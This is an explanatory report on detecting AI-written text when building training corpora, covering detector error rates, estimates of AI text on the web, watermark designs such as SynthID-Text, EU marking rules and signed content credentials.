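A detector gives each text a score, and the developer chooses a *threshold*, the score at which a text counts as AI-written. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of human texts it flags by mistake. With a looser threshold, the detector flags more AI text but also more human text.

Most detectors follow one of two designs. The first is a classifier trained to tell human texts from similar ones that language models wrote or edited. The company Pangram sells such a classifier and has released a smaller, free one called Open Pangram. Open Pangram is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the EditLens dataset, which pairs human texts with versions that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models wrote or edited. Its scores run from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), with AI-edited text in between.

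The second design, a zero-shot test, needs no examples of AI text. It relies on the fact that language models tend to choose words that other language models also find likely, which gives their text low perplexity. Perplexity alone is a poor guide, however, because an odd subject makes even AI text hard to predict, while a human cliché is easy to predict. Binoculars, a test published in 2024, corrects for this with two related language models:

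score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

The top line measures how unlikely, on average, one model finds the words in the text. The bottom line measures how unlikely it finds the words that the second model would have predicted at the same points. If the two averages are 2.1 and 3.0, the score is 0.7, and a low score suggests that AI wrote the text. An unusual subject raises both averages, so its effect on the score mostly cancels out. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested Binoculars on texts by GPT-4o. The scores averaged 0.745, and Binoculars caught all of the texts. Wrapping the same texts in the code of a web page raised the average to 0.823, and Binoculars missed 11 per cent of them.

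### How much of the web contains AI text

The amount of AI text left after filtering depends on how much there was to begin with. The most thorough estimate of AI text on the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They scored 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They estimate that 23.6 per cent of such pages contained text that AI had generated or edited by August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

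These figures are not simple counts of flagged pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of the human texts in a test collection. On English pages captured before 2022, when the web held very little AI text, it flagged 4.5 per cent, and they treated all of these as false positives. They measured sensitivity on collections of known AI texts. Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of the English texts in RAID, a large collection written mostly by models from around 2023, but only 36.3 per cent of AI texts in other languages. If both error rates are known, the true share follows from the flagged share:

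true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the detector flags 20 per cent of a set of English pages, the true AI share is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23 per cent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. Their statistical model estimates error rates and AI shares together for small groups of similar pages, adds Binoculars as a second detector for English, and allows the error rates to change once after 2021. It then weights each group by its number of pages on the web.

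| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

The last two rows group sites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. The highest-scoring group includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, while the lowest-scoring includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two lowest-scoring of the six groups account for 79 per cent of the increase since December 2021.

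Much of the growth therefore probably comes from pages that advertise services and say little about values. But opinion writing is affected too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector flagged 4.5 per cent of opinion articles and 0.7 per cent of news articles from the same period in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

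Visokay and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent for the overall share, but this understates the uncertainty. When they assumed that the error rates had never changed, the estimate rose to 27.7 per cent, although this version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 per cent, depending on how much drift they allowed. They couldn't tell from the data which kind of drift was right. An increase in flagged pages may mean more AI text, or that more human text now looks like AI text, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell which.

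Binoculars, the second detector, didn't help much either, because it performed close to chance on real web pages. The estimate also implies that about 2 per cent of pages already contained AI text in December 2021. That looks high for a time before the first widely used chatbots, so some false positives may have survived the correction.

### Why other estimates differ

Two other well-known estimates are about 10 per cent and 35 per cent. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026) ran 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots through the detector Open Pangram. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that Open Pangram flagged about 10 per cent of pages in July 2026, with a similar share on .com sites and roughly 1 per cent on .edu and .gov sites.

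The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues, for English-only pages a month later, is 32.8 per cent, about three times Pew's. The two teams used the same archive and detector but prepared the text differently. Pew's researchers included short pages and scored all the text on a page, while Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other clutter and dropped pages with little text. They estimate that without these steps the detector would have flagged 13 to 19 per cent of English pages.

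Pew's figure is still lower than that, and different thresholds may explain some of the remaining gap. Pew's set-up flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 per cent for Visokay and colleagues. A stricter threshold misses more AI text, and Pew didn't correct for misses.

Dolezal and colleagues measured the share of AI text among newly published pages. They took the Internet Archive's first captures of English pages, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025 the detector classed roughly 35 per cent of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. A snapshot of the whole web includes many older pages, so its share is lower.

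Pew's researchers also got 35 per cent for pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages state a date, and Pew's figure covers more than three years rather than a single month, so the match is partly a coincidence.

A developer who filters a complete new snapshot should use the AI-generated share for the whole web, but one who adds only recent pages to a frozen corpus should use the higher share for new text.

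The share of AI text also varies outside ordinary web pages. Russell and colleagues found signs of AI in 9.1 per cent of 186,507 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that 20 per cent of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between 2023 and early 2026 contained more than a quarter AI text. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

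The studies of web pages and newspapers all relied on Pangram detectors, and Pangram employees co-wrote the newspaper study. If these detectors share a weakness, the agreement between the studies won't reveal it.

### What remains after filtering

The share of AI text left after filtering is the *residual contamination*. Let p be the share of AI text before filtering, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The filter keeps p(1 − s) of AI text and (1 − p)(1 − f) of human text, so

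residual contamination = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p = 24 per cent, an assumed sensitivity of 90 per cent and an assumed false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the filter keeps 2.4 pages with AI text and 75.2 human pages out of every 100, so about 3.1 per cent of the pages it keeps contain AI text. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with an asterisk on every assumed input.

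| Text to be filtered | AI share before | Sensitivity | Human text lost | AI share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 24% | 90%* | 1%* | 3.1% |
| Newly published pages | 35% | 90%* | 1%* | 5.2% |
| English pages, Open Pangram | 32.8% | 72% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| Non-English pages, Open Pangram | 15%* | 36.3% | 1%* | 10.2% |

The first two rows use optimistic figures for a free detector. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram's sensitivity for fully AI-generated English text appeared to be 90 per cent when the test included texts from the collection it was trained on, but 72.5 per cent without them. For non-English pages, replacing the assumed 15 per cent with their estimate of 17.0 per cent raises the residual contamination to 11.6 per cent. The sensitivity of 36.3 per cent is rough, because the test texts came from 2023-era models and didn't include French, Spanish or Japanese.

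Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, does much better. In the same study it caught about 87 per cent of the English texts in RAID and 71 per cent of the non-English texts, and it flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. At these rates, the residual contamination would be about 6 per cent for both English and non-English pages, with almost no loss of human text. But Pangram charges by the word, and the cost kept Visokay and colleagues from running it on their full sample.

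The only expense of using Open Pangram is computation. At the measured speed of about 30 pages a second, one copy would take about 20 months to process the usable pages of a typical snapshot, and a hundred copies would take six days.

These percentages also determine how much distortion remains in a recorded opinion after filtering. In the invented example about AI in schools, adding 250 model-written posts to 1,000 human ones raised apparent support from 50 to 60 per cent. A filter with 90 per cent sensitivity and 1 per cent false positives would leave 25 of the model's posts and 990 human ones, and apparent support would fall to 51 per cent. With a sensitivity of 36.3 per cent, 159 of the model's posts would remain, and apparent support would still be 57 per cent.

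Residual contamination also increases as the web fills with AI text, even if the detector doesn't get worse. If half of all pages contained AI text, the filter with 90 per cent sensitivity would leave 9.2 per cent contamination instead of 3.1. A developer could loosen the threshold to compensate. If that raised sensitivity to 99 per cent and false positives to 10 per cent (both figures are invented), residual contamination at today's share of AI text would be below 0.4 per cent. The filter would also discard a tenth of the human-written text. Someone building a corpus can accept false positives more easily than a university deciding whether a student cheated, but the loss harms the corpus if the discarded text comes mainly from certain kinds of people or writing.

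### Text that detectors misjudge

AI-edited text is the most important hard case for an anchor, because edits can shift the opinion a text expresses. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model. The model had typically written about three quarters of the text. Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent of them and Binoculars 34 per cent. Where the model had written less than a quarter of the text, the Pangram detectors flagged as few as about one in four. A trained classifier can therefore catch heavy rewriting but will miss many light edits. When it does flag a lightly edited text, the developer loses writing that is mostly a person's own.

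Detectors are less reliable on short texts. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 62 per cent of AI texts of up to ten words but also flagged 35 per cent of human ones. It was nearly perfect above 50 words, which is also the minimum length for Open Pangram. Many people say what they think is right or wrong in comments, reviews and social media posts, which are often shorter than this. A preference rating is even harder to check because it is a single choice with no text.

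Classifiers also depend on the models they were trained to recognise. Pangram's commercial detector missed text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two old OpenAI models that only continue a text and had no training as assistants. Dolezal and colleagues considered this unimportant for their purposes because the public mostly uses chatbots. But it suggests that the detector recognises the style of assistants, so it could also miss text from a future model with a different style.

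Nobody can measure how well a detector catches a new model's text until someone has collected samples of it, so the error rate is unknown for a time after each release. People who want to hide that a text is AI-generated can also rewrite it until it gets past the detector, so tests on unaltered output overstate how much of this text a filter will catch.

Translation can also hide AI text. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English newspaper articles into 12 languages and ran the detector again. The translations received lower AI scores on average, and flagged articles were far more likely to lose their flag than unflagged articles were to gain one. This is one reason developers should be wary of low measured shares of AI text in other languages.

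Detectors also make the opposite error and flag human text that resembles model output. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9 per cent of English pages on the most central sites, compared with 2.7 per cent on the least central ones. Its false positives also tended to cluster on particular sites, perhaps because it reacted to page templates. On pages that mix English with another language, it flagged 28.5 per cent of the text from before 2022, ten times as much as Binoculars did. If 11.6 per cent of the English pages on the most central sites contain AI text and Open Pangram catches 72 per cent of them, close to half of the pages it flags there are human. Discarding every flagged page would remove a lot of good human writing from the sites that least need filtering.

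Developers can avoid most of these losses for old pages by keeping any text that an archive captured before 2022, but they have no such check for text written since then.

The false positive rate may be higher for recent human writing, because researchers measured it on pages from before 2022. If people have since picked up phrases from chatbots, their writing will look more like AI text than those pages did. A filter would then discard some people's writing because AI influenced their style, even though the opinions may be their own.

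Detector errors matter most when someone treats a flag as proof that AI wrote a particular text. Visokay and colleagues describe how, in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers hadn't reached a decision when the study appeared. A developer can use known error rates to correct an estimate of the overall percentage of AI-written text, but this doesn't show which flagged authors wrote their own work.

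### Errors on the writing of non-native speakers

The best-known evidence of bias in AI detectors comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are to predict. Writers with a limited vocabulary choose more predictable words, and several of the detectors treated predictability as a sign of AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

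Current commercial detectors have much lower error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. In the three admission rounds before applicants could make much use of ChatGPT, the detector GPTZero flagged virtually no essays. Isley and colleagues found no sign that it made more mistakes on essays by international applicants or by those who had submitted English test scores. Russell and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of 0.08 per cent for Pangram from an independent test, and company figures of at most 0.1 per cent in the languages they studied.

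These results don't prove that the bias has gone. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many people who take TOEFL. Isley and colleagues also counted only essays that GPTZero classed as AI-written with high confidence, which keeps false positives low for everyone. A developer who loosened the threshold to catch more AI text could bring back some of the bias. Open Pangram's high error rate on pages that mix languages is another reason for caution, although a page may mix languages because it has an English menu, not because its author is bilingual.

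Even a detector that made no mistakes would remove a larger share of non-native speakers' writing, because they use AI more. In the 2025 admission round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69 per cent of international applicants and 39 per cent of domestic ones. Many of the flagged essays may express the applicant's own views in better English, and removing them makes the corpus less representative.

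### Whether detection has a limit in principle

Some researchers doubt that detection can keep working as models improve. In 2023, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on every possible detector. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher AI score than a random human text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If t is the difference between the model's writing and human writing, then

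AUROC ≤ 1/2 + t − t²/2

Here t is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the model produces every text as often as people do, and 1 if the two never produce the same text. At t = 0.1, no detector can score above 0.595. As models learn to imitate people more closely, t should shrink, and even the best detector would get closer to random guessing.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that the limit depends on how much text the detector sees. Suppose a phrase occurs in 60 per cent of a model's sentences and 40 per cent of human ones. For a single sentence, t is 0.2 and the limit is 0.68. For 25 independent sentences, t rises to 0.69 and the limit to 0.95, because small differences add up. Detection remains possible for long texts unless the model matches human writing exactly. The improvement will be smaller in practice because real sentences in one text aren't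 independent, and a ten-word comment is too short to benefit from it.

The limit described by Sadasivan and colleagues also matters only once models get near it. On RAID, Open Pangram's AUROC was 0.939. By the formula, this requires t to be at least 0.65, so the models in that collection were still writing very differently from people. Human readers miss much of the difference. The admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues scored 0.70 when judging whether essays were AI-written.

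Post-training also rewards what raters prefer rather than similarity to ordinary human writing, so assistants' style may stay recognisable even as their abilities improve. But a company could make its models write more like people, and the theory does not rule this out.

The reply by Chakraborty and colleagues suggests filtering by whole website rather than by page, since many pages by the same author supply more evidence. But false positives also cluster by site, so a template that misleads the detector could cause the filter to reject every page that uses it. Dolezal and colleagues consider detection reliable for now but warn that this may not last. They suggest that preserving verifiable human participation online may require proof of a text's human origin, recorded as the person writes it.

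## Watermarks and the laws that require AI text to be marked

Detectors that rely on a text's style become less reliable if models learn to write more like people. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the company running a model builds into the model's choice of words, and a matching test can find it later, however human the text sounds. Since August 2026, European Union law has required AI providers to mark the text their systems generate, with a transition period for older systems. A developer who collects new text for an anchor could discard everything that carries a mark and lose almost no human writing. Unmarked AI text would remain, though, and most of the AI text published so far probably has no mark.

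### How the green-list watermark works

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known design in 2023, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which determines how likely that token is to come next. The watermark changes the scores slightly:

1. A program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
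2. It uses the number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. A different previous token would give different lists.
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token as usual, but green tokens now come up more often than they would by chance.

If green tokens together have a 50 per cent chance of coming next, δ = 2 raises that chance to 88 per cent. But if one red token has a 99 per cent chance, the same δ raises the chance of a green one only from 1 to about 7 per cent. The mark is therefore weak wherever one token is far more likely than the rest, as in a legal formula or a sentence the model copies from the user.

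To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. They don't need the model itself. If the text has T tokens, of which G are green, and the green list always contains a share γ of the vocabulary, then

z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the green-token count is above what chance would produce. We would expect an unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 to contain about 100 green tokens. If it has 140, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7, and fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high. A 20-token comment with the same proportion of green tokens has only 14, which gives z = 1.8. About 6 per cent of unmarked comments of that length would score as high, so the test can't reliably show whether the comment is watermarked.

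At a threshold of z = 4, the test wrongly flags about one human text in 32,000. On a billion human-written pages, it would make about 32,000 errors, while a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would make ten million. The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence, which is untrue when a page repeats the same phrase many times. Testers can reduce this problem by counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

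### SynthID-Text and tournament sampling

The green-list method makes some words more likely and others less likely, which can lower the quality of the text. In 2024, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an alternative, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*. Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot.

*MirrorMark* (2026) describes how SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The model first draws a number of candidate tokens according to its normal probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking value, g, for every token in each round. In each round, the program pairs the candidates, and the one with the higher g in each pair advances. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

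The default setting has 30 rounds with two candidates in each match, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). A real tournament would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion for every token, so programs calculate the winner's probabilities directly. If g is either 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, one round changes the probability p of a token to

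new p = p · (1 + g − W)

where W is the total probability of all tokens whose value is 1. The table applies the formula to a model choosing between three words.

| Word | Before the round | g = 0 for "useful", 1 for the others | g = 1 for "useful", 0 for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| useful | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| helpful | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| handy | 20% | 30% | 10% |

The two right-hand columns average to the original probabilities. The same holds for any assignment of values and its opposite, and since both are equally likely, a round leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general proof, which covers any number of rounds. It also restates that, for longer output, the program must leave out the watermark whenever the same preceding tokens recur, because a single key would otherwise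 favour the same words each time. This matters for an anchor because a watermark that consistently favoured certain words might also favour certain opinions.

The test for SynthID-Text works much like the green-list count. It adds up the g-values of all tokens over all rounds and compares the sum S with what unmarked text would give. *TextSeal* (2026) uses the formula

z = (S − N·μ₀) / (σ₀ · √N)

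N is the number of values, and μ₀ and σ₀ are their mean and standard deviation in unmarked text. With 30 rounds, a 200-token text has 6,000 values. If their mean is 0.53 instead of 0.5, z is already about 4.6.

Google's researchers also proposed a trained detector. *TextSeal* avoids it because its results depend on its training texts, and because a false positive could amount to wrongly accusing someone of using AI. Google's researchers proposed a weighted score as well, but *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) finds that the simple average performs almost as well. A developer filtering a corpus would probably prefer the z-score too, because its error rate is known without training examples.

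### What a corpus builder needs from a mark

A mark is useful for filtering only if it is still in the text when the developer collects that text. When someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum, any label shown beside the answer and any data stored in the file are lost, but a pattern in the words is copied with them.

Rewriting weakens the pattern. In the green-list method, whether a token is green depends on the token before it, so the signal survives only where both tokens do. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens in the earlier example at random, only a quarter of the neighbouring pairs remain, the expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to 110, and z drops from 5.7 to 1.4. In a text of 2,000 tokens, z would still be about 4.5 after the same proportion was replaced. A long article can therefore remain detectable after editing that would hide the watermark in a short post.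 Translation into another language replaces nearly every token, which removes almost all of the signal.

The developer also needs access to the test. Companies have a reason to keep their keys secret, because anyone with the key can remove or forge the mark. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed that even without the key, attackers could learn to do both from a model's output for less than 50 dollars. If companies won't share their keys, the developer has to send every text to every company's testing service. A typical Common Crawl snapshot has more than a billion usable pages, so checking it against ten companies' marks would take more than ten billion queries.

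The largest gap is in coverage. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that detect a watermark by querying a model repeatedly, without the key. The tests reliably detected SynthID-Text in a Gemma model where the researchers had enabled it. They found no trace of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash when run through the API, which was consistent with Google's statement that it had added the watermark to the Gemini website and app. At the time, the same company's text could therefore be marked or unmarked depending on how a customer reached the model. People who download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without a watermark.

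Even perfect watermark coverage would show only whether a person or an AI chose the words. A post that a user writes and a chatbot rephrases may carry a mark, although the opinion is mostly the user's. If the user instead asks the chatbot for an opinion and types it out in her own words, the text has no mark.

### Finding marked text in a trained model

Watermarks can also show whether a model was trained on watermarked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues trained models on example answers that another model had written with a watermark. The trained models picked up some of the watermark's word patterns, because the same key favours the same tokens in the same context. The researchers could detect this with high confidence (p < 0.00001) even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked.

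A developer can use this to check its filter. If the finished model's writing shows traces of another company's watermark, marked text got through. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* confirms that this evidence can be extremely strong, with p-values as low as 10⁻⁶³ for SynthID-Text. But it also shows that someone who wants to hide the source can remove the trace, either by rewriting the training text to break up the pattern or by adjusting the finished model's output. The check is therefore better at catching developers who let marked text through by accident than those who try to hide it. It also can't detect AI text that was never watermarked.

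### The provider's hidden mark in EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read. In some cases, it also requires *deployers*, the organisations and professionals who use a system, to tell readers that AI produced a text they publish. A corpus builder would mostly rely on the provider's mark, because it applies to far more text.

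The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what both duties involve. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. According to the guidelines, a provider must mark generated or altered text, images, audio and video, and offer a way to detect the mark. The techniques must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty also applies to providers based elsewhere if they offer their systems in the EU.

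The marking requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market before that date may lawfully produce unmarked text until 2 December. Providers don't have to mark anything their systems generated before August. Text from the three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release will therefore stay unmarked unless the company that produced it had already chosen to use a watermark, as Google did.

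A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, turns these general requirements into specific measures. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the final version, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), most AI content needs at least two kinds of machine-readable mark, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. That is roughly 150 words in English, so the code exempts most comments and many social media posts. The cut-off makes sense statistically because short texts give weak z-scores, but it lets AI text go unmarked in the kind of writing where people often state their values.

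Under the code, providers must also make their watermark tests work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this, for example, through a shared testing service or a public signal in the content that indicates which test to run. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, points out that checkers currently have to try each system in turn.

Testing must in principle be free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if their costs are substantial. Freshfields lists the groups guaranteed free and unlimited access, which include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers but not companies collecting training data. The law firm PLMJ adds that the code lets only specialists use less reliable tests, such as those for watermarks in free-form text. It is unclear whether a company filtering a billion pages would count as a specialist.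 The guidelines favour public standards that anyone could run on their own device. These would suit a corpus builder much better, but none exist yet for watermarks.

### Editing and translation

Under the guidelines, providers don't have to mark source code, very short outputs such as single words and captions, or messages that pass only between machines. The law also makes exceptions for *standard editing* and for changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. According to the guidelines, these exceptions cover grammar corrections and light polishing of style, but not summaries or rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

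This boundary is hard to apply when a person writes an opinion and a model edits it. A rewrite that turns a mild remark into a strong endorsement clearly changes the meaning, but many of the shifts that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured were smaller. A provider could reasonably call one such edit polishing, because the bias is visible only across many texts. Under the exception, the edits that are hardest for a detector to find may therefore go unmarked.

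The guidelines also count AI translation as a minor alteration, which is reasonable for readers who want to know whose article they are reading. But this creates a loophole that affects corpus builders, because a marked English article can be translated into an unmarked Portuguese one without breaking the rule. Signatories of the code promise not to strip existing metadata from material their systems transform, but translation still removes a watermark in the choice of words.

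### The publisher's visible label

The deployer's duty is much narrower. It applies to AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. Readers must be able to see the label without a special tool. The duty doesn't cover novels, ordinary advertising or private messages. It also doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, so someone who posts a chatbot's argument about abortion under her own name needn't label it.

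The most important exception is for text that a person has reviewed. Someone with relevant knowledge must have examined the substance, including the facts, and a named person or organisation must take editorial responsibility. A spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough, and the exception lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the review. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label once an editor has properly checked it, but a self-published AI book on climate change that nobody reviewed needs one. According to Freshfields, publishers who follow the code must document their review procedures but don't have to record each review, so an outsider can't easily tell whether an unlabelled article was AI-written and then reviewed or never involved AI.

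Human review protects readers from false claims, which is largely the label's purpose. It does much less to keep AI opinions out of a corpus, because an editor can confirm every fact without changing the model's emphasis and judgments. The exception covers only the visible label, so the provider must still put the hidden mark in the text, although an editor's rewriting may weaken it.

Texts published before 2 August 2026 need no label. A deployer who publishes an AI-generated text after that date must label it, even if AI generated it earlier, when the provider had no duty to mark it.

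An early draft of the code would have made publishers distinguish fully AI-generated text from AI-assisted text. The final version dropped this classification and offers three optional icons: one for fully generated content, one for content that AI has modified, and a basic one for either. A corpus builder who wants to keep lightly edited human writing would benefit from the distinction, but can't rely on publishers to make it.

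### Rules outside the EU

Other governments have also introduced marking rules, many of them aimed at fake pictures, voices and videos. The table compares the EU's rules with China's 2025 labelling measures, India's 2026 amendment to its Information Technology Rules, South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's AI Transparency Act. The last column gives the date set in each law.

| Rule | Is text covered? | Machine-readable mark? | Who must apply it? | In effect from |
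|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, hidden mark | Yes, except minor edits and very short text | Required | Providers of AI systems | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) |
| EU, visible label | Only on matters of public interest | No | Organisations and professionals who publish the text | 2 August 2026 |
| China | Yes | Required, in the file's metadata | Companies offering the AI service | 1 September 2025 |
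| India | No, only audio and visual content | Required where technically feasible | Online services that let users create such content | 20 February 2026 |
| South Korea | Yes | Optional, as one way of labelling | Companies offering AI products or services | 22 January 2026 |
| California | No, only images, video and audio | Required | Developers of systems with over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 (postponed from 1 January) |

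China's rules are the closest to the EU's. They require a hidden label in a file's metadata and a visible label on some AI text, and platforms that distribute files have to check the metadata. But the metadata is lost when someone copies a paragraph from the file into a web page, and China's rules only encourage watermarks. Of the rules in the table, only the EU's, as interpreted in its code of practice, lead to a mark that stays with copied text. The Indian and Californian rules don't help filter a text corpus.

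### Whether developers use the marks

None of these rules requires an AI developer to check for marks when collecting training data. They are meant to protect people who see or hear AI content. The European Commission's guidelines list many groups that should benefit from the hidden mark, including researchers, the media, online platforms and copyright holders, but they don't mention developers who want to keep AI text out of a training set. Platforms that only host text also have no duty under Article 50 to preserve marks, although the guidelines encourage them to.

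There is also little evidence so far of how well providers comply. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories of the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These companies run many of the most widely used chatbots, so the commitment could eventually cover much of the AI text published. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The law still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU, but they would have to show compliance by other means.

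Signing is a promise, however, and does not show that a provider's text carries a detectable mark. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that no single technique currently meets all four of the law's requirements, that common benchmarks are missing, and that providers will at first rely on their own internal tests. Much will also depend on how strictly national authorities interpret the rules. They can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

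A regulator or outside researcher could check whether a company has switched on a known type of watermark, because the methods in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* need only access to a model. The results will be more informative after 2 December 2026, when the transition period for older systems ends. They still wouldn't show how many marks survive on the web, which is the figure a corpus builder needs.

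### What a missing mark shows

A strong z-score is good evidence that a model chose the words, apart from forgery and pages that quote a chatbot. The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence in the other direction. Let p be the share of pages that contain AI text, and c the share of those pages on which a developer could find a mark. After the developer discards all marked pages, the share of AI text among the rest is

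p(1 − c) / (1 − p·c)

Several things reduce c, and their effects multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of AI text comes from systems with a watermark that the developer can test for, 60 per cent of this text is long enough to test, and the mark survives in half of that. Then c is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 per cent. If p is also 24 per cent, roughly the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web, removing all marked pages lowers the AI share only to about 19 per cent. To lower it to 3 per cent, the developer would need to find marks on 90 per cent of the AI pages.

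For text from before August 2026, c is close to zero except where a company added marks voluntarily, so a missing mark is almost no evidence that a human wrote the text.

Marks can still improve other filters by giving developers samples for testing a detector as soon as a new model's text appears online. If a detector flags 70 out of 100 marked pages, its sensitivity for that model is roughly 70 per cent. This estimate will usually be somewhat too high, because the pages that keep their marks are the ones people have edited least, and detectors recognise unedited text most easily. A developer could also discard every page that has a mark or is flagged by the detector, which would catch more AI text than the detector alone and add hardly any false positives. Neither filter can confirm that a person wrote the remaining pages, which requires separate evidence, such as a credential attached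 to the work while its author is writing it.

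## Proving that a person wrote a text

Detectors and watermarks can only give a developer reasons to reject a text. To accept a text as human-written, the developer needs a record that starts early in the writing process. Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that nobody can extract typing data from a finished document, so software has to collect it while the author writes. Developers can no longer create such a record for most text published since ChatGPT's release.

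For new text, a developer could ask for a signed file record, a writing log, a declaration by the author, or a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person. All four could be genuine even if a model composed the text.

### Signed content credentials

A content credential is a signed record of a file's origin. The main standard is C2PA's *Content Credentials*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A program gathers statements about the file, such as which software made it and whether AI took part, adds a hash of the content and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone who receives the file can then make two checks:

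the signature matches the signer's public key

hash(text received) = hash in the signed record

If both checks succeed, the reader knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the text since. C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, but the signer is often the company behind the software rather than the author. The checks also succeed when the signed statement is false. If an editing program signs a pasted chatbot essay as human writing, the reader cannot tell from the record that the essay came from a chatbot.

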